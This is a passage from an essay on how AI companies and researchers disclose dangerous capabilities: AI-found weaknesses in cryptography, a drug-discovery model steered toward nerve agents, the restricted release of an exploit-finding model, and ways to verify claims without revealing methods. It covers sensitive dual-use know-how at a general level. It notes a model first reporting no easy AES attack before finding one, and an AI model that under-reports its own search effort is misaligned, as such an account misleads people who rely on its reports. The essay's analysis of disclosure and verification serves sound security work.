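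A vague warning also encourages people to guess. After the NSA's announcement, the investor Nic Carter suggested in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) that either a laboratory had found a faster way for ordinary computers to solve the problems behind older systems, or the agency was worried about lattices. The companies ruled out the second explanation three days later. Google and Mozilla had meanwhile announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used older standard. They may have had several reasons, but attackers can watch what well-informed companies replace first, much as Flyorov noticed which papers had stopped appearing.

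Chris Peikert, a member of the review group, made a different complaint in an article of November 20, before most of the rumours. He said that AI companies publish their successful attacks but seldom report the ones that failed, so nobody knows which systems have survived a serious attempt. According to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*, he argued that this uncertainty "does real damage" because it could make people abandon sound systems. The review group later asked companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had spent.

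Anthropic partly met this request with the lattice papers, which reported finding no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Reporting more is harder while a company is hiding a weakness, because if it listed every system that had survived, readers would look for the ones it had left out. The company could safely report all its failed attacks on the new post-quantum standards, which owners have to choose among, because the secret weaknesses are in other systems. The review group could hold the rest in confidence.

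A failed attack is also weak evidence unless the company explains how hard the model tried. When Anthropic asked Claude to improve on known attacks against AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data, it first reported that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher kept telling it to look for something harder. After several days it found an attack at least 200 times faster than earlier ones of the same kind, though only on a weakened form of AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. A report written after the first attempt would have made AES look more resistant than it was.

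### A drug-discovery model and nerve agents

Four years earlier, a small drug company had to decide how much to publish about a dangerous ability of its software. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, describes an experiment for a conference organised by Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, which works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Urbina's employer, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals in North Carolina, had software that proposed new molecules and predicted their effects. The software normally marked down molecules that looked toxic, but for the experiment the team made it favour them.

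In less than six hours, the software proposed 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents known, and several other chemical weapons, although the training data contained none of these agents. The software predicted that some of the new molecules would be even more toxic. The team published the result but withheld the molecules and the details needed to repeat the work. They wrote that they could erase the molecules but "cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them."

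The figure of 40,000 is less alarming than it sounds because it counts predictions, and nobody made or tested any of the molecules. Such predictions are often wrong for unfamiliar chemicals, and some of the molecules might have been unstable or nearly impossible to make. Terrorists have also not lacked designs. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995 with sarin, which chemists had known since the 1930s. The cult had trained chemists and a purpose-built factory, but the sarin it made was impure. Jonas Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguishes chatbots, which may let more people cause harm, from specialised design tools, which may increase the harm an expert can cause. Urbina's software is a design tool, and it gave nobody the skill to make a weapon.

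Withholding the molecules was sensible, since a defender had little use for a list of thousands of untested poisons. But the team revealed the idea, which was a large part of the method for someone who already ran similar software. Urbina and colleagues admitted that the idea had never occurred to them in all their years of designing drugs. Their admission supports both sides, because without the paper other people might not have thought of it, but neither would the developers who could restrict access to such tools. They suggested that companies offer their models through controlled online services and set up a way to report misuse. A warning to developers had to include enough of the idea to explain why they should act. The case is weaker for repeating it to a mass audience, as members of the team later did in a Netflix documentary.

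### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public, because the model could find and exploit flaws in almost every program the company tried it on. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to a first group of partners that included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use the model for defence and share what they learned. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The programme later grew to about 200 firms, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

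Few outsiders could test Mythos, so rumours about it spread easily. In June Senator Mark Warner recounted a private briefing in which the head of the NSA said Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised exercise. People online turned this into a story about a real attack.

Less than five months after Anthropic's announcement, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which was almost as good as Anthropic's model at attacking browsers, and maintainers were still far behind with repairs.

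The limited release was still worthwhile, because once a partner repaired a flaw in those months, a criminal with GLM-5.3 could no longer use it on an updated machine. But the programme was much better at finding flaws than at getting them fixed. Anthropic could have given maintainers more money for repairs, even if that had left less for finding more flaws.

The arrangement also left independent scientists at a disadvantage. The cryptographer who wrote *some notes about anthropics new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) had neither access to Mythos nor $100,000 to run it. Anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the published code, but only Anthropic and the people it gave access to could find out what else the model could break. In his article, Peikert asked companies to give academic cryptographers their strongest models and enough computing time to test them.

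### Checking a claim without learning to repeat it

Anyone who reports a dangerous ability but keeps the details secret is asking others to trust them. Companies can exaggerate what their models do or make honest mistakes. Claude took about a week to find an attack on a weakened version of AES, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

Some attacks can be proved by their result, without explaining the method. HAWK's designers had published weakened challenge keys for people to attack, and anyone who can produce a valid signature under one of these keys, on a message someone else chose, must have broken it. Markku-Juhani Saarinen argued on the NIST mailing list that AI-assisted attacks should always come with a working demonstration on a scaled-down target or a proof that a computer can check. OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to give such a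 demonstration for the December weaknesses, but the choice of target would reveal which system was weak.

Whoever makes a discovery can also keep it secret and later prove that they had it on a certain date. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters from which nobody can feasibly recover the text. In April, Anthropic published hashes of its reports on unrepaired flaws that Mythos Preview had found. When it releases a report, readers can compute the report's hash and compare it with the published one to confirm that the text has not changed.

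Posting a hash of a short text can reveal the text, because people can guess it. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had heard about the lattice research, posted a hash of the main paper's title on November 29. A person can try plausible titles until one produces the same hash, and the title was public by the next morning. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random string to the title before hashing it. Even then, a hash shows only that the text existed, not that it is correct.

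Google's quantum researchers found a way to prove more. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, reported two new designs for the calculation that a quantum computer would need to break the signatures behind Bitcoin. They estimated that a machine with fewer than half a million physical quantum bits could do it, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. They thought it was no longer prudent to publish such designs, but they also feared that an unsupported claim could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies by itself. They therefore published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets other people verify a statement without seeing the evidence for it. In outline, it works as follows:

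1. A program reads the secret design, counts its parts and runs it on a set of test problems.
2. A hash of the design determines the test problems, so the researchers cannot simply pick ones that a faulty design happens to solve.
3. The researchers publish a short mathematical certificate that the program ran correctly and the design passed. Anyone can check the certificate, but it does not reveal the design.

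A flawed design has a small chance of passing the tests. If it fails on 1% of problems, its chance of passing 1,000 random tests is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000.

The certificate hides the design, but the published size of the calculation is a clue to it. In the mailing-list discussion *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, Ivezic (2026) explained the proof. In the same discussion, Marcel Tiepelt compared Google's figures with earlier published work and guessed that the team had used similar improvements. The guess may be wrong, but an expert who knows how good a solution is can tell which ideas are worth trying.

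AI makes this problem worse because once a company reports that a certain model found an attack, anyone who can use that model can ask it to look for the same thing. The prompts Anthropic published for the AES result contained hardly any mathematics and were mostly instructions to aim higher and not to change the target. If the public can use a model, its name, the target and the cost of the search may therefore be nearly as useful as the method. This may be why the companies withheld the exact dates of their December discoveries, and it gives them a good reason to stop their public models from helping with similar attacks, as they have promised.

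Evaluators can avoid much of the danger by testing models on designs that nobody uses. Anthropic and researchers at three universities built CryptanalysisBench, a public collection of ciphers on which anyone can test a model. Two Claude models tested on it broke SpoC, a complete encryption design that never became a standard. Readers can check every step of such an attack, and a thief gains little from it unless the same technique also works on a cipher in use. Evaluators can also report the test conditions, such as how many attempts the model had, how much they cost and whether its safeguards were on, because readers need these details to tell a reliable ability from one lucky run.

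No certificate could prove that a model would help a beginner make a virus, because that depends on what people manage to do in a laboratory. Evaluators can publish the success rates from trials like the one with 153 novices and give the full instructions and transcripts to a second institute that repeats the work. Readers would then have to trust two institutes, which is safer than trusting one as long as the second does not depend on the first or on the model's developer for funding.
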